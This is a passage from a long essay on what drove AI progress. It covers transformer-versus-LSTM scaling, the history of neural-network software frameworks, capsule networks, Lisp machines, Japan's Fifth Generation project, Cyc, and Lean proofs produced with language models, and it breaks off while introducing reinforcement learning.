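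Newer data have not resolved the question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) could not test whether progress depends on scale, because it had too few suitable models across a wide enough range of compute.

### How far to trust the 352-fold figure

The main objection, from Epoch AI, is that the slopes might change over the five orders of magnitude between the experiments and the conclusions. The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM. The transformer's advantage in 2023 is 352-fold before the correction to the Chinchilla rule and about 1,300-fold after it. An LSTM would then need about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to match a transformer trained with $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. That is eight orders of magnitude more compute than the largest LSTM in the study used.

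Small errors in the slopes matter a lot over such distances. Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured error at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

The LSTMs may also have performed worse than they could have. Gundlach and colleagues followed good practice from 2017, tuned the learning rate, and checked that one layer worked better than two. But they found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers had spent years finding the best way to scale transformers. Their LSTMs also sent error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformers could learn from connections across 128. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slopes. For example, researchers long thought SGD, a simple training procedure,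 was much worse than its rivals for transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

Later work on LSTMs gives this objection some support. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (Feng, Tung and colleagues, 2024) simplified the LSTM so that it could train on all positions at once, and found it competitive with transformers on a range of tasks. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) kept more of the original design. Its method guesses all the hidden states together, then corrects them in parallel. Three rounds of correction were enough, and the method was up to 665 times faster than going through the text step by step. The team used it to train adapted LSTMs with 7 billion weights, which predicted text about as well as transformers of similar size. If the extrapolated gap applied to these LSTMs, they should have done clearly worse.

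These redesigned networks suggest that the LSTM was at a disadvantage partly because researchers hadn't worked on it enough. They don't show that an ordinary LSTM would have kept up, because they draw on what researchers learned after 2017. The new training method combines Newton's method, which is centuries old, with a parallel algorithm from the 1980s.

The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of its size. The difference in slopes appears within the range of the experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found the same pattern in speech recognition. Figures such as 352 and 3,360 are rough extrapolations.

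### What a small test can tell a forecaster

A forecaster who tested the transformer only at $10^{15}$ FLOP would have found an advantage of about eightfold and might have assumed it was constant. At smaller scales the advantage may disappear, since the fitted curves cross at about $10^{13}$ FLOP, although that is also outside the measured range. An idea can therefore look mediocre, or even worse than its rivals, at the scale where researchers first try it.

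The remedy is to test at several scales, which need not be expensive. The final experiments by Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight V100 GPUs, which Nvidia launched in 2017. A forecaster could have run similar experiments soon after the transformer appeared and learned that its advantage grew with scale, though not how large it would become.

Small tests can also make an idea look better than it will prove at large scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Forethought describes a study in which filtering the training text helped small models but became harmful with enough compute. Results from a small model, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence unless they come with a measure of how the effect changes with scale.

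Computing power alone did not produce the transformer. AlexNet's training run in 2012 used several hundred times as much compute as the transformers that already had a 7.9-fold advantage over LSTMs. The chips of 2012 were therefore fast enough for a transformer to outperform an LSTM, but nobody had designed one. The transformer's inventors relied on some newer ideas, such as the residual connections that became popular in 2015, so building one in 2012 would have required several inventions at once. This is good evidence that ideas matter in their own right, even though most of the transformer's eventual value depended on later growth in compute.

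More compute also makes good ideas easier to find. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss the difference. On this view, growth in compute makes it easier to predict that such ideas will be discovered, though not what they will be.

Forecasters often multiply a trend in compute by a separate trend in algorithms. If much of the measured progress in algorithms comes from using the same few ideas at larger scale, the two trends are not independent, and a slowdown in compute would slow both. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version of this dependence, in which capability equals $\min(A, T) \times T$, where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. Once $A$ exceeds $T$, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches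 up.

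## Software frameworks and the ideas they made cheap or costly to try

The transformer's designers chose one way of scoring attention over another because fast code for it already existed. Such choices often depend on software, since an idea that needs new low-level code takes far more work to test than one that doesn't. A software framework is a library that lets researchers define and train neural networks without writing low-level code. It calculates the derivatives that training needs and runs the arithmetic efficiently on a particular chip.

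### Automatic differentiation

The backpropagation formulas given earlier apply to a plain stack of layers. A researcher who wanted a different design once had to derive new formulas by hand and then program them. In *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) call this slow and prone to error. A wrong derivative often makes the network learn badly without crashing the program, so a researcher can mistake a programming error for a flaw in the idea.

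Automatic differentiation removes this work. Suppose a program calculates $u = wx$ and then $y = u^2$, with $w = 3$ and $x = 2$, so that $u = 6$ and $y = 36$. To find how $y$ responds to the weight $w$, the library records the two operations as they run. It then goes through them backwards, applying a stored rule for each:

$$\frac{dy}{du} = 2u = 12, \qquad \frac{du}{dw} = x = 2, \qquad \frac{dy}{dw} = 12 \times 2 = 24$$

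Raising $w$ to 3.01 does increase $y$ by about 0.24. The researcher can replace $u^2$ with $u^3$ by changing one line. The library then applies its rule for cubes, $3u^2 = 108$, and gets $108 \times 2 = 216$. Without the library, the researcher would have to derive the new formula and rewrite the backward calculation to match, which is easy for two steps but not for hundreds. The method also works with loops and branches, because it needs only the list of operations that ran.

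According to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the earliest references to automatic differentiation date from 1964. Engineers used it for fluid dynamics and weather models, but Baydin and colleagues report that machine-learning researchers and specialists in the technique were largely unaware of each other until recently, and sometimes rediscovered each other's results. Machine learning lacked knowledge that another field already had, and a forecaster could not have predicted from trends in chips or data when it would acquire that knowledge.

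### SN and Lush

In 1987 LeCun wanted to build a network that applied the same filters all over an image, but no suitable software existed. He and Léon Bottou, then a student, spent about six months writing the simulator SN, which later trained the 1989 digit reader. LeCun finished SN as a new postdoc in Hinton's group in Toronto, before he built the convolutional network. In an interview with Mitchell for the podcast *Machine Learning*, LeCun recalls that Hinton thought he was doing nothing at the time. LeCun arrived at Bell Labs in October 1988 with working code, and within two months he beat all earlier results on the zip-code digits.

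*SN* (2024), an English translation of Bottou and LeCun's 1988 paper, shows how the simulator saved work. One command built a network with 400 inputs, 50 hidden units and 76 outputs, and another chose random starting weights from a range suited to the number of connections. In *Yann LeCun*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun says that most people had to program backpropagation from scratch in a language such as Fortran or C. He says they chose bad starting weights or made the network too small, and many gave up when it failed. Some of what Hinton counted as errors of method therefore came from lacking knowledge that a few groups already had and could have passed on in software.

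Hooker makes a related argument about programming languages. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers favoured Lisp and Prolog, which suit logical expressions but made neural networks cumbersome to program. Hooker names MATLAB as the first clearly suitable language and dates it to 1992, although it had been on sale since 1984. MATLAB users could write matrix arithmetic almost as it appears in a textbook, but they still had to derive the gradients themselves.

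SN complicates this argument because it was built around Lisp. Bottou and LeCun conceded that Lisp was poorly suited to numerical work, so they used it only to describe networks and direct the training, and wrote the heavy arithmetic in C. In a test on a small network, SN was slightly faster than a simulator written in Pascal. The language was therefore a smaller obstacle than the work of building the tools. LeCun and Bottou had to write their own Lisp interpreter and later, with Patrice Simard, a compiler. LeCun doubts that anyone who did not fully believe in neural networks would have done that work.

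Around 1991 Bottou and LeCun added modules to SN that each did their own forward and backward calculations and that users could join into a graph, much as in current frameworks. LeCun says AT&T's lawyers would never have let them give the code away, but a company Bottou helped to found sold licences for a version of SN. According to Bottou's page on the company, *Neuristique s.a*, a cheque reader built with SN processed about 10% of all American cheques over more than ten years. AT&T released most of its code in 2001, and Bottou and LeCun combined the available pieces into a free system called Lush. Lush did not support GPUs, and became less relevant once researchers depended on them.

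LeCun blames software only in part for the decline of neural networks in the 1990s. His main complaint in the interview with Mitchell is that researchers chose methods because of the theory behind them, even where neural networks performed better. Free software might have led to more working examples, but it would not have provided the theory.

### From Torch to PyTorch

Torch, an open-source machine-learning library, first appeared in 2002, according to *Machine Learning in Python* (2020). A group at the Université de Montréal began developing Theano in 2008. Users wrote a formula in Python, and Theano worked out the gradients and generated code for an ordinary processor or a GPU. They could switch between the two by changing one setting. *Theano* (Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues, 2016) reports 38,000 downloads in a month and about 250 contributors.

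*Caffe* (Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2014) gave people who worked with images a simpler option. They could describe a network layer by layer in a plain text file and reuse the trained models that came with the framework, so they no longer had to program a standard convolutional network themselves.

All these frameworks needed fast kernels, the small programs that carry out one operation on a chip. Convolution is hard to make fast because a direct version has seven nested loops, and the best way to arrange them depends on the chip's memory. Each framework's developers had been writing their own kernels and retuning them for new chips. Nvidia took over this work with a library called cuDNN. Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014) report in *cuDNN* that the library made Caffe 36% faster on a standard model. The same code reached 23–35% of one GPU's peak speed and 30–51% of a newer one's, without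 the user having to retune it.

Google released TensorFlow in 2015, and Facebook released PyTorch in January 2017. The first versions of TensorFlow, like Theano, required the user to define the whole calculation before running any of it. This made it awkward to express a loop whose length depended on the data, and Theano had a special operation for loops. PyTorch, following earlier frameworks such as Chainer, records operations as the program runs, so ordinary Python loops and conditions work. *Machine Learning in Python* notes that this flexibility reduces speed, but by 2019 PyTorch was the most-used framework at all the major deep-learning conferences, and TensorFlow had added a similar mode.

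*PyTorch* (2019) acknowledges that ease of use is hard to measure, so it uses PyTorch's share of all framework mentions in new papers as a proxy. Such figures show which tool researchers chose, but not how many of their ideas they would have dropped without it.

### Capsule networks

Frameworks are tuned for a limited set of operations, so ideas built from other operations are harder to try. The best-known example is the capsule network, which Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton built in 2017 to fix weaknesses of convolutional networks. Convolutional networks handle rotated objects and unfamiliar viewpoints poorly, and they do not explicitly represent how parts form a whole.

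A capsule is a group of units whose output is a vector. The vector's length stands for the probability that some object or part is present, and its direction stands for properties such as position and angle. Each capsule $i$ in one layer multiplies its vector $u_i$ by a learned matrix to predict the vector of each capsule $j$ in the next layer. A procedure called routing by agreement then decides how much each prediction counts:

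$$\hat{u}_{ij} = W_{ij}\,u_i, \qquad v_j = g\!\left(\sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat{u}_{ij}\right), \qquad b_{ij} \leftarrow b_{ij} + \hat{u}_{ij}\cdot v_j$$

Here $g$ shrinks a vector to a length below one, and a softmax turns the scores $b_{ij}$ into the weights $c_{ij}$. The network repeats the last two steps several times. If a nose capsule and a mouth capsule predict the same position for a face, their weights towards the face capsule grow.

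This capsule network design fits a GPU poorly because it has a separate small matrix for every pair of capsules instead of one large matrix, and because the rounds of routing have to run in order. *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* (2021) reports that existing frameworks could not optimise the many small matrix multiplications in a version that also slides capsules across an image.

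Paul Barham and Michael Isard ran into these problems while working on capsule networks at Google. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), they argue that tool builders keep speeding up five-year-old benchmarks while making new ideas harder to explore. Capsule operations ran reasonably well on CPUs. On GPUs and TPUs, the fastest approach in TensorFlow or PyTorch was to rebuild the capsule operations from ones the frameworks already supported, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

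Barham and Isard also tried compilers that search automatically for a fast kernel. For an ordinary convolution, the code was still eight times slower after an hour of searching. For another kernel, about 17 minutes of searching produced code that ran faster than a hand-tuned version, but a whole network may need many kernels. They called the result a "performance cliff" for anyone whose calculation was not already on the list of important ones.

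A few people could get past some of these obstacles. In *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions* (2018), two Princeton students, Nair and Jiang, used one of these compilers to make training 2.2 times faster. At the rate Cireşan's group quoted, computing power per euro grows eightfold in three to five years, enough to offset even an eightfold handicap. Convolutional networks would gain just as much from the faster chips, but capsule networks should have reached any fixed level of accuracy only a few years late.

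### Whether capsule networks were any better

Capsule networks may instead have stalled because the idea, at least in this form, didn't work. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues trained 121 versions on small images and did not find the hierarchy of parts and wholes that was supposed to appear. In a typical network with 16 capsules per layer, capsules in the middle layers sent their output to fewer than two destinations on average, almost regardless of the image. By the fourth layer, only about six of the 16 were active. The researchers traced this to error signals that faded as they passed back through the layers, leaving many capsules untrained. The capsules' activity also changed when the image rotated, although it was supposed to stay the same.

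Mitterreiter and colleagues put the best capsule network's accuracy on ImageNet at 60%, compared with about 90% for the best convolutional networks and transformers. The comparison is unfair because the leading models used far more compute and data, but a single AlexNet had already reached 59% in 2012 using two gaming graphics cards.

Slow kernels can't easily explain why capsule networks failed on small images, where researchers had enough compute to train them fully. Mitterreiter and colleagues cite work in which deeper capsule networks were no more accurate, routing did not help classify images, and a network handled shifted and rotated digits better without it. *Capsule Network Is Not More Robust Than Convolutional Network* (2021) argues that earlier claims of an advantage for capsule networks lacked thorough comparisons, and finds that a convolutional network with a few borrowed components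 can be more robust.

Some evidence does favour capsules. *Capsules with Inverted Dot-Product Attention Routing* replaced routing one layer at a time with a version that updates all layers at once, and matched the performance of a standard convolutional network with a quarter of the weights. But this was on small images, and fewer weights do not necessarily mean less computation. Better tools might also have let researchers try more repairs, much as later work improved the LSTM. On balance, faults in the idea explain more of capsules' failure than faults in the software do. Barham and Isard measured a real inefficiency in the software, but capsule networks are a weak example of a good idea that lost because of it.

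### Moving code from one chip to another

A researcher can also run into trouble when using standard operations on a less common chip. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) sampled more than 60 functions from each of three frameworks. The samples included both very popular functions and ones that hardly anyone used. They ran each framework's own tests on an Nvidia GPU and a Google TPU. The table gives the share of functions that failed at least some tests.

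| Framework | Failures on GPU | Failures on TPU |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

The most common reason for failure was that nobody had written the operation for that chip. Popular functions did no better than rare ones. Of the PyTorch functions that ran on both chips, 81% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. Sorting was about 6,000 times slower, while convolution took only 1.5 times as long.

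These slowdowns overstate how much a real training run would slow down. The tests were so short that one-off steps, such as compiling code and copying data, took up a large share of the time, as Mince and colleagues acknowledge. The versions they tested are also several years old, so the failure rates do not describe the frameworks of 2026. The problem was not inherent in the chips, since JAX, which Google designed with TPUs in mind, worked on both GPUs and TPUs.

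### Custom kernels and code-writing AI

Mainstream ideas can also run far below a chip's potential until somebody writes an efficient kernel for them. Standard implementations of attention wrote the table of scores for every pair of positions to the GPU's main memory and then read it back. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues introduced FlashAttention, which computes the table in blocks in the chip's small, fast memory and never stores the whole table. It gives the same result and made training GPT-2 up to three times faster. Nvidia's engineers had used a similar technique for convolution in cuDNN eight years earlier.

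Experts have to redo such work for new hardware. The second version of FlashAttention used only about 35% of the capacity of Nvidia's H100 chip, and a third version in 2024 raised that to 75%. They make this effort for attention because nearly every language model uses it. FlexAttention, which PyTorch added in 2024, generates fast kernels from a few lines of Python, but only for variants of attention. It makes ideas close to the mainstream easier to try but does little for ideas like capsules.

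Code-writing AI could help with ideas further from what existing frameworks support. It is well suited to writing kernels, because programmers can check a new kernel against a slow, simple version and time it. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had made a FlashAttention kernel about 32% faster. Experts had already tuned that kernel heavily, so gains should be larger and easier on a kernel that nobody has tuned. This is good reason to think that trying unusual ideas takes less programming work in 2026 than it used to, though a kernel for a popular operation is only indirect evidence. Repeating Barham and Isard's capsule experiment with current models and counting the hours of human work would test this directly.

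Better code can't change which operations a chip runs fast. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg, on Computer Architecture Today, describe how researchers recast all sorts of problems as chains of matrix multiplications to benefit from decades of work on compilers and chips. Code for a problem that doesn't fit this form will still run slowly, however good the programmer is.

### Cause or consequence

LeCun built SN to try convolutional networks, so in that case the software came first. Most later tools came after neural networks had already succeeded. Krizhevsky wrote custom GPU code for AlexNet in 2012, although Torch and Theano already existed, so the breakthrough didn't require a general framework. When Nvidia released cuDNN in 2014, most entries in that year's ImageNet contest already ran neural networks on GPUs.

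Computer vision had switched to neural networks before TensorFlow or PyTorch existed. Those frameworks then let far more people work in the field and test variations in days. This probably sped up the many improvements in method after 2014, though there isn't enough evidence to estimate by how much.

Software can appear faster than chips or data once people want it. Nvidia published a tuned library two years after AlexNet, whereas WordNet took decades and faster chips arrived on a schedule that AI researchers did not control. Forecasters can therefore expect a delay of a few years when an idea has already shown results but lacks good tools. The delay can be much longer for an unproven idea, because few people will write tools for it. A tool's adoption figures are weak evidence about the ideas people use it for. *Unveiling the frontiers of deep learning* (2023) notes that Theano's developers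 stopped work on it in 2017. They had reported 38,000 downloads a month a year earlier, and the field it served kept growing after they stopped.

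## Lisp machines, the Fifth Generation project and Cyc

Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit facts and rules and uses logic to draw conclusions from them. In the 1980s companies and governments built computers, programming languages and a huge collection of facts for it, believing these were what it lacked. Symbolic AI therefore got its tools in advance, whereas most software frameworks for neural networks appeared after the networks had begun to work. These projects are a rare test of whether supplying an idea with hardware, software and data is enough to make it succeed.

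### What a Lisp machine did in hardware

Much symbolic AI research used the programming language Lisp. A variable in Lisp can hold a number, a word or a list, and its type is known only when the program runs. Before adding two values, an ordinary computer therefore needs extra instructions to check that both are numbers. Programmers could switch off these checks to make programs run faster, but then a mistake might produce a wrong answer instead of an error message.

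Lisp machines, which researchers at MIT invented in the 1970s, checked the types of values in hardware. *Symbolics Architecture* (Moon, 1987) describes the machines made by Symbolics, a company that former MIT researchers helped to found in 1980. Every value carried a tag of two or six bits that gave its type. To add two values, the machine computed their sum as if both were small integers while it read their tags, and used the sum only if the tags showed that both were. The check took no extra time, and the tags increased the memory needed by about 10%.

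Moon compared a Symbolics machine with two conventional ones, after adjusting for clock speed. On a Lisp test, the Symbolics machine was 2.1 times as fast as the Motorola 68020, a mass-market chip. It was 1.75 or 3.9 times as fast as a VAX minicomputer, depending on which version of Lisp the VAX ran. The conventional machines had their safety checks switched off, so the comparison favoured them.

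However, the choice of Lisp version alone changed the VAX's speed by a factor of 2.2, about as much as the special hardware gained over the Motorola chip. Moon had also scaled the Motorola result down from 16 MHz to 10 MHz, and at the chip's real speed the special hardware was only about 1.3 times as fast. Moon warned readers not to take the numbers very seriously, and expected conventional hardware to stay "a couple of years ahead" because it had a larger market. If chips double in speed every two years, a two-year lead is enough to offset a twofold advantage from special hardware.

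### Who bought Lisp machines, and why they stopped

In *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, Symbolics co-founder Weinreb describes two kinds of customer for Lisp machines. Universities and corporate laboratories bought them to write software, often with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and Symbolics did well with these customers. It also needed customers who would buy a machine just to run a finished program, but only ICAD, a design-software maker, ever offered a product that ran solely on Symbolics machines.

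Symbolics's product revenue fell from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $82.1 million in 1987 and $55.6 million in 1988, according to Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues in *Symbolics, Inc*. They estimate that a Symbolics machine cost perhaps five times as much as one from DEC, the maker of the VAX. By then Sun and other companies were selling general-purpose workstations that ran Lisp well enough for most purposes, along with a growing range of other software. Intel and Motorola kept making the chips for such computers faster and cheaper.

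Symbolics also caused some of its own problems. It designed its own monitors, signed long leases on offices it did not need, and required customers who wanted only its software to buy its hardware too. DARPA cut its funding in the late 1980s. Around 1988 customers turned against expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from specialists, because their promoters had promised too much. Some of these programs did pay off. Weinreb cites one that helped American Express staff spot fraudulent card use, with an estimated annual return of 45–67% on the investment.

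### The Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) planned for symbolic AI on a much larger scale. It launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and set up an institute, ICOT, to run it. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) gives the main technical goal as a prototype with a thousand processors that could make between 100 million and one billion logical inferences per second. The project lasted 11 years, one more than planned, and cost 54.15 billion yen, which *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts to $417 million.

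The project began with Prolog, a language in which programs consist of facts and rules. One rule might be that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z. To answer whether Ann is Carl's grandparent, the program replaces the question with two smaller ones, whether Ann has a child Y and whether Y is a parent of Carl. Each replacement is one inference. If Ann has several children, the program tries one and goes back to try the next if that one fails.

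Many processors could explore such alternatives at once, but standard Prolog had no way to express parallel work. ICOT therefore built the project around a new language, KL1. *Parallel Basic Software* (Chikayama, 1994) reports that ICOT dropped Prolog's automatic search from KL1 to get better control over parallel execution. ICOT then had to build a separate theorem prover, partly to replace that search.

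ICOT built five models of its parallel inference machine (PIM), each with special circuits for KL1. The largest had 512 processors, so the project reached a thousand processors only if several machines are counted together. *Report on ICOT* (Stickel, 1992), an outside evaluation, confirmed that the project had met the lower speed goal of 100 million inferences per second.

The table compares the speeds ICOT gave in *What is PIM?* with the speeds of ordinary workstations given in Uchida's *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project* (1994).

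| System | Processors | Million inferences per second |
|---|---|---|
| One PIM processor | 1 | 0.3–0.6 |
| Largest PIM | 512 | about 250 |
| Sun workstation | 1 | 2 |
| DEC Alpha workstation | 1 | 3.7 |

The figure of 250 million seems to be one processor's speed multiplied by 512, not a measurement. The PIM figures also come from a very simple task, joining lists together. Even so, by late 1993 one ordinary processor was as fast as several PIM processors. Between 27 and 50 ordinary processors would have reached 100 million if passing data between them had taken no time.

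ICOT also ran a more direct test of its special hardware. A new version of KL1 translated programs into C and used only simple instructions of the kind found on ordinary chips. On the PIM itself, this version ran about as fast on average as the one that used the special circuits. The comparison somewhat favored the new version, which did not have to be ready for parallel work and used shorter memory addresses. Still, the result surprised Chikayama's team, and it suggests that the special circuits contributed little to the speed of a single processor.

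### The verdicts

A high-level MITI committee praised the results on academic grounds. It also concluded, in Uchida's summary, that they were too far from what the market needed for computer companies to commercialise them within a few years. ICOT released the software free of charge, but at first nearly all of it ran only on PIMs.

Outside computer scientists came to similar conclusions. Bibel's *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) called the project an "outstanding success" as science but put its economic impact so far at "probably close to zero". Bibel admitted sympathising with the project from the start, which makes the judgement about economic impact more persuasive than the praise. Gallaire, who wrote *Report on FGCS Project*, had never believed in the grandest aims but had expected some practical use by the end. Shapiro's *Report* (1992) said the applications showed that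 the approach was practical, but not that it was better than the alternatives.

The project's leaders had meanwhile changed what they counted as success. The original vision included computers that could understand what people wanted, but the project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that parallel processing, not language comprehension, was now the main goal. In a 1992 New York Times story that Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, Fuchi conceded that the project was being criticized for failing to achieve "such grand goals".

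A forecaster who tracked only inferences per second would have seen the Fifth Generation project hit its target roughly on time. But Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, predicted in a 1983 book about the project that knowledge engineering, the building of such systems, would dominate computing by the 1990s, and it did not.

### Cyc and the supply of common sense

Cyc was an attempt to supply the data that symbolic AI needed. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to the Fifth Generation project. Lenat's earlier programs had used rules of thumb to search for new ideas. They made some promising discoveries, but their progress then stalled. He concluded that such programs needed common sense and that people would have to type it in.

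Lenat (1995) gives examples of the assertions the team entered into Cyc: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Lenat expected that once Cyc had enough of these assertions, it would learn the rest by reading and running its own experiments.

Accounts agree that in 1986 Lenat expected Cyc to need about 250,000 rules, but they differ on the expected labour. The IT History Society gives 350 person-years, while another account gives at least 1,000 and probably twice that. The team delivered a far larger system. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a history by Yuxi Liu that gives totals of about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

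Cyc therefore had about 120 times as many entries as planned, though Lenat's rules and Liu's assertions may not be exactly the same unit. Lenat forecast the effort well if the higher labour estimate is right, but Cyc did not begin to learn on its own as predicted. Lenat had named a far smaller amount in advance, which weakens the reply a supporter can always make, that 30 million assertions were still too few.

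Language models later learned most of this kind of knowledge from ordinary text, so hand-written rules were not the only source. Lenat had also thought that such obvious facts were unlikely to appear in print, even in children's books. He was right in a narrow sense, since few people write that half a table is not a table, but a story in which somebody saws up a table for firewood implies the same fact.

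In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus defends Lenat's goal for Cyc, arguing that somebody still has to get machines to represent common sense and reason about it. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) admires Cyc as an experiment but concludes from it that logic alone is not enough. These views are compatible, because Marcus is defending the goal more than Cyc's method.

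### Why more processors helped so little

Exponential growth in search is one explanation for the disappointing results. If a program has $b$ choices at each step and the solution is $d$ steps away, it may have to examine

$$N = b^{d}$$

possibilities. A computer that is $S$ times faster can examine $S$ times as many in the same period, which lets it look further ahead by

$$\Delta d = \frac{\log S}{\log b}$$

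steps. With eight choices per step, a machine with 512 processors gets only three steps further than a single processor, because $8^3 = 512$. This is true even if every processor is fully busy, as they nearly were in ICOT's theorem prover, whose speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors.

The formula also explains where the machines did help. ICOT's theorem prover settled some open problems about quasigroups, which are tables in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column. Mathematicians can state such problems exactly, and a program can search the possible tables systematically, so a few more steps can be enough to finish. Understanding a conversation has no comparable list of possibilities, and Gallaire warned in 1992 that parallelism "cannot be the answer to all difficult problems".

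### Which explanation fits the evidence

Competition from mass-market chips explains why Symbolics and the PIM failed, but not why symbolic AI declined. Those chips could run Lisp and KL1 too, and soon delivered more inferences per second for less money. If speed had been the bottleneck, symbolic AI should have improved sharply in the 1990s, when ordinary computers quickly got faster. Instead, companies kept using rule-based programs for narrow tasks, and the broader ambitions faded.

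Another defence is that ICOT supplied the right inputs but ran out of time to use them. Bibel estimates that the teams wrote their KL1 software in about two and a half years, after the machines and the language were ready. Shapiro accepts that this was short but thinks the artificial setting mattered more, since the applications were chosen by researchers rather than by people who needed them. A shortage of time can't explain the outcome of Cyc, which Lenat worked on for almost 40 years.

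The remaining explanations are that the idea was wrong and that its supporters built the wrong inputs. These explanations are hard to separate because the choice of inputs followed from the idea. People who thought intelligence consisted of applying rules built larger collections of rules and faster ways to apply them. They lacked a way to learn from examples which rules mattered in a given situation and which of thousands of possible steps to try next, and neither a faster PIM nor a larger Cyc provided one.

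Logic worked where people had already stated the problem exactly, as with quasigroups, and where the task was narrow, as with credit cards. The evidence counts only against the more ambitious claim that handwritten rules and fast inference would be enough for general intelligence. In the formula for complementary inputs, supporters of that claim increased two inputs while a third stayed close to zero.

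### Lean and the language models

Something close to that third input did arrive, and it made symbolic tools much more valuable. Leonardo de Moura began developing Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, at Microsoft in 2013. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Volunteers have built Mathlib, a Lean library with definitions and proofs from most of undergraduate mathematics and much beyond it.

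Writing such proofs by hand is slow. In 2003 Thomas Hales announced a project to produce a computer-checked version of an existing proof about the densest way to stack spheres. Using older proof checkers, a large team finished it in 2014. Proof checkers had existed since the late 1960s, but few mathematicians used them because checking a proof with one took far more work than writing it in ordinary language.

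Language models can do this work. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combined a language model with a search for proofs in Lean, solved three of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026), the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

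The search formula suggests why the combination works. If a proof has 20 steps with eight plausible choices at each, a blind search may have to examine $8^{20}$ possibilities, or about $10^{18}$. If a language model can reliably narrow each choice to two, that falls to $2^{20}$, or about a million. In this invented example, good guesses can shrink the search by far more than the 512-fold speed-up from ICOT's largest machine.

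Lean helps the model in return. Language models make mistakes, and one wrong step can ruin a long proof. Lean's kernel rejects the wrong step at once, so the model can try again without waiting for a person. Developers can also use this check to reliably reward correct proofs in training. At 1,000 lines a day, a mathematician would need more than 46 years to read the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof. It would still take about two and a half months to read a later version of 76,000 lines, which Michael Rubinstein (November 2026) confirmed by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

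### Were symbolic tools waiting for a complement?

Proof checkers had worked correctly for decades but were held back largely by the lack of a ready supply of proofs to check. Language models provided one, which made the Lean proof checker and its Mathlib library much more valuable, although the basic idea had not changed. Backpropagation similarly became more valuable when GPUs arrived.

But the language models contributed much more to the combination than Lean did. In 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six Olympiad problems in ordinary language, without a proof checker, and human experts graded the solutions. Testing one model on the same problems with the same computing power, with and without the kernel's feedback, would measure Lean's contribution better.

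Lean's success does not vindicate the plans of the 1980s. ICOT and Lenat wanted logic to produce the ideas, whereas Lean mainly checks ideas that a neural network proposes. Lean also works in a field with exact definitions, where a step is either valid or not. Cyc's assertions lack that precision. Even the rule that you have to be awake to eat has exceptions, since some sleepwalkers eat, and no kernel can find those exceptions by checking the logic.

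## Trial-and-error learning in language models and in robots

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, making actions that earn reward more likely. It requires a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded, such as a proof checker in mathematics, and a program that succeeds at least occasionally. For a long time, few programs outside games and simple control tasks succeeded often enough. Pretrained language models then did so in mathematics and code, which made the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026 possible. Roboticists disagree about whether a comparable model exists yet for physical work.

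### The exploration problem

A policy is the part of a program that chooses its next action, and today it is usually a neural network. Suppose a task takes nine steps, with ten possible actions at each step and only one of them right. A policy that acts at random succeeds once in $10^9$ tries. A policy that chooses correctly 77% of the time at each step succeeds about once in ten, because $0.77^9 \approx 0.1$. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in language models, whose chance of producing a correct solution falls exponentially with the number of steps.

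Failures alone teach the policy almost nothing. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method used by the Chinese company DeepSeek, a language model answers each question 16 times, and the program scores answer $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

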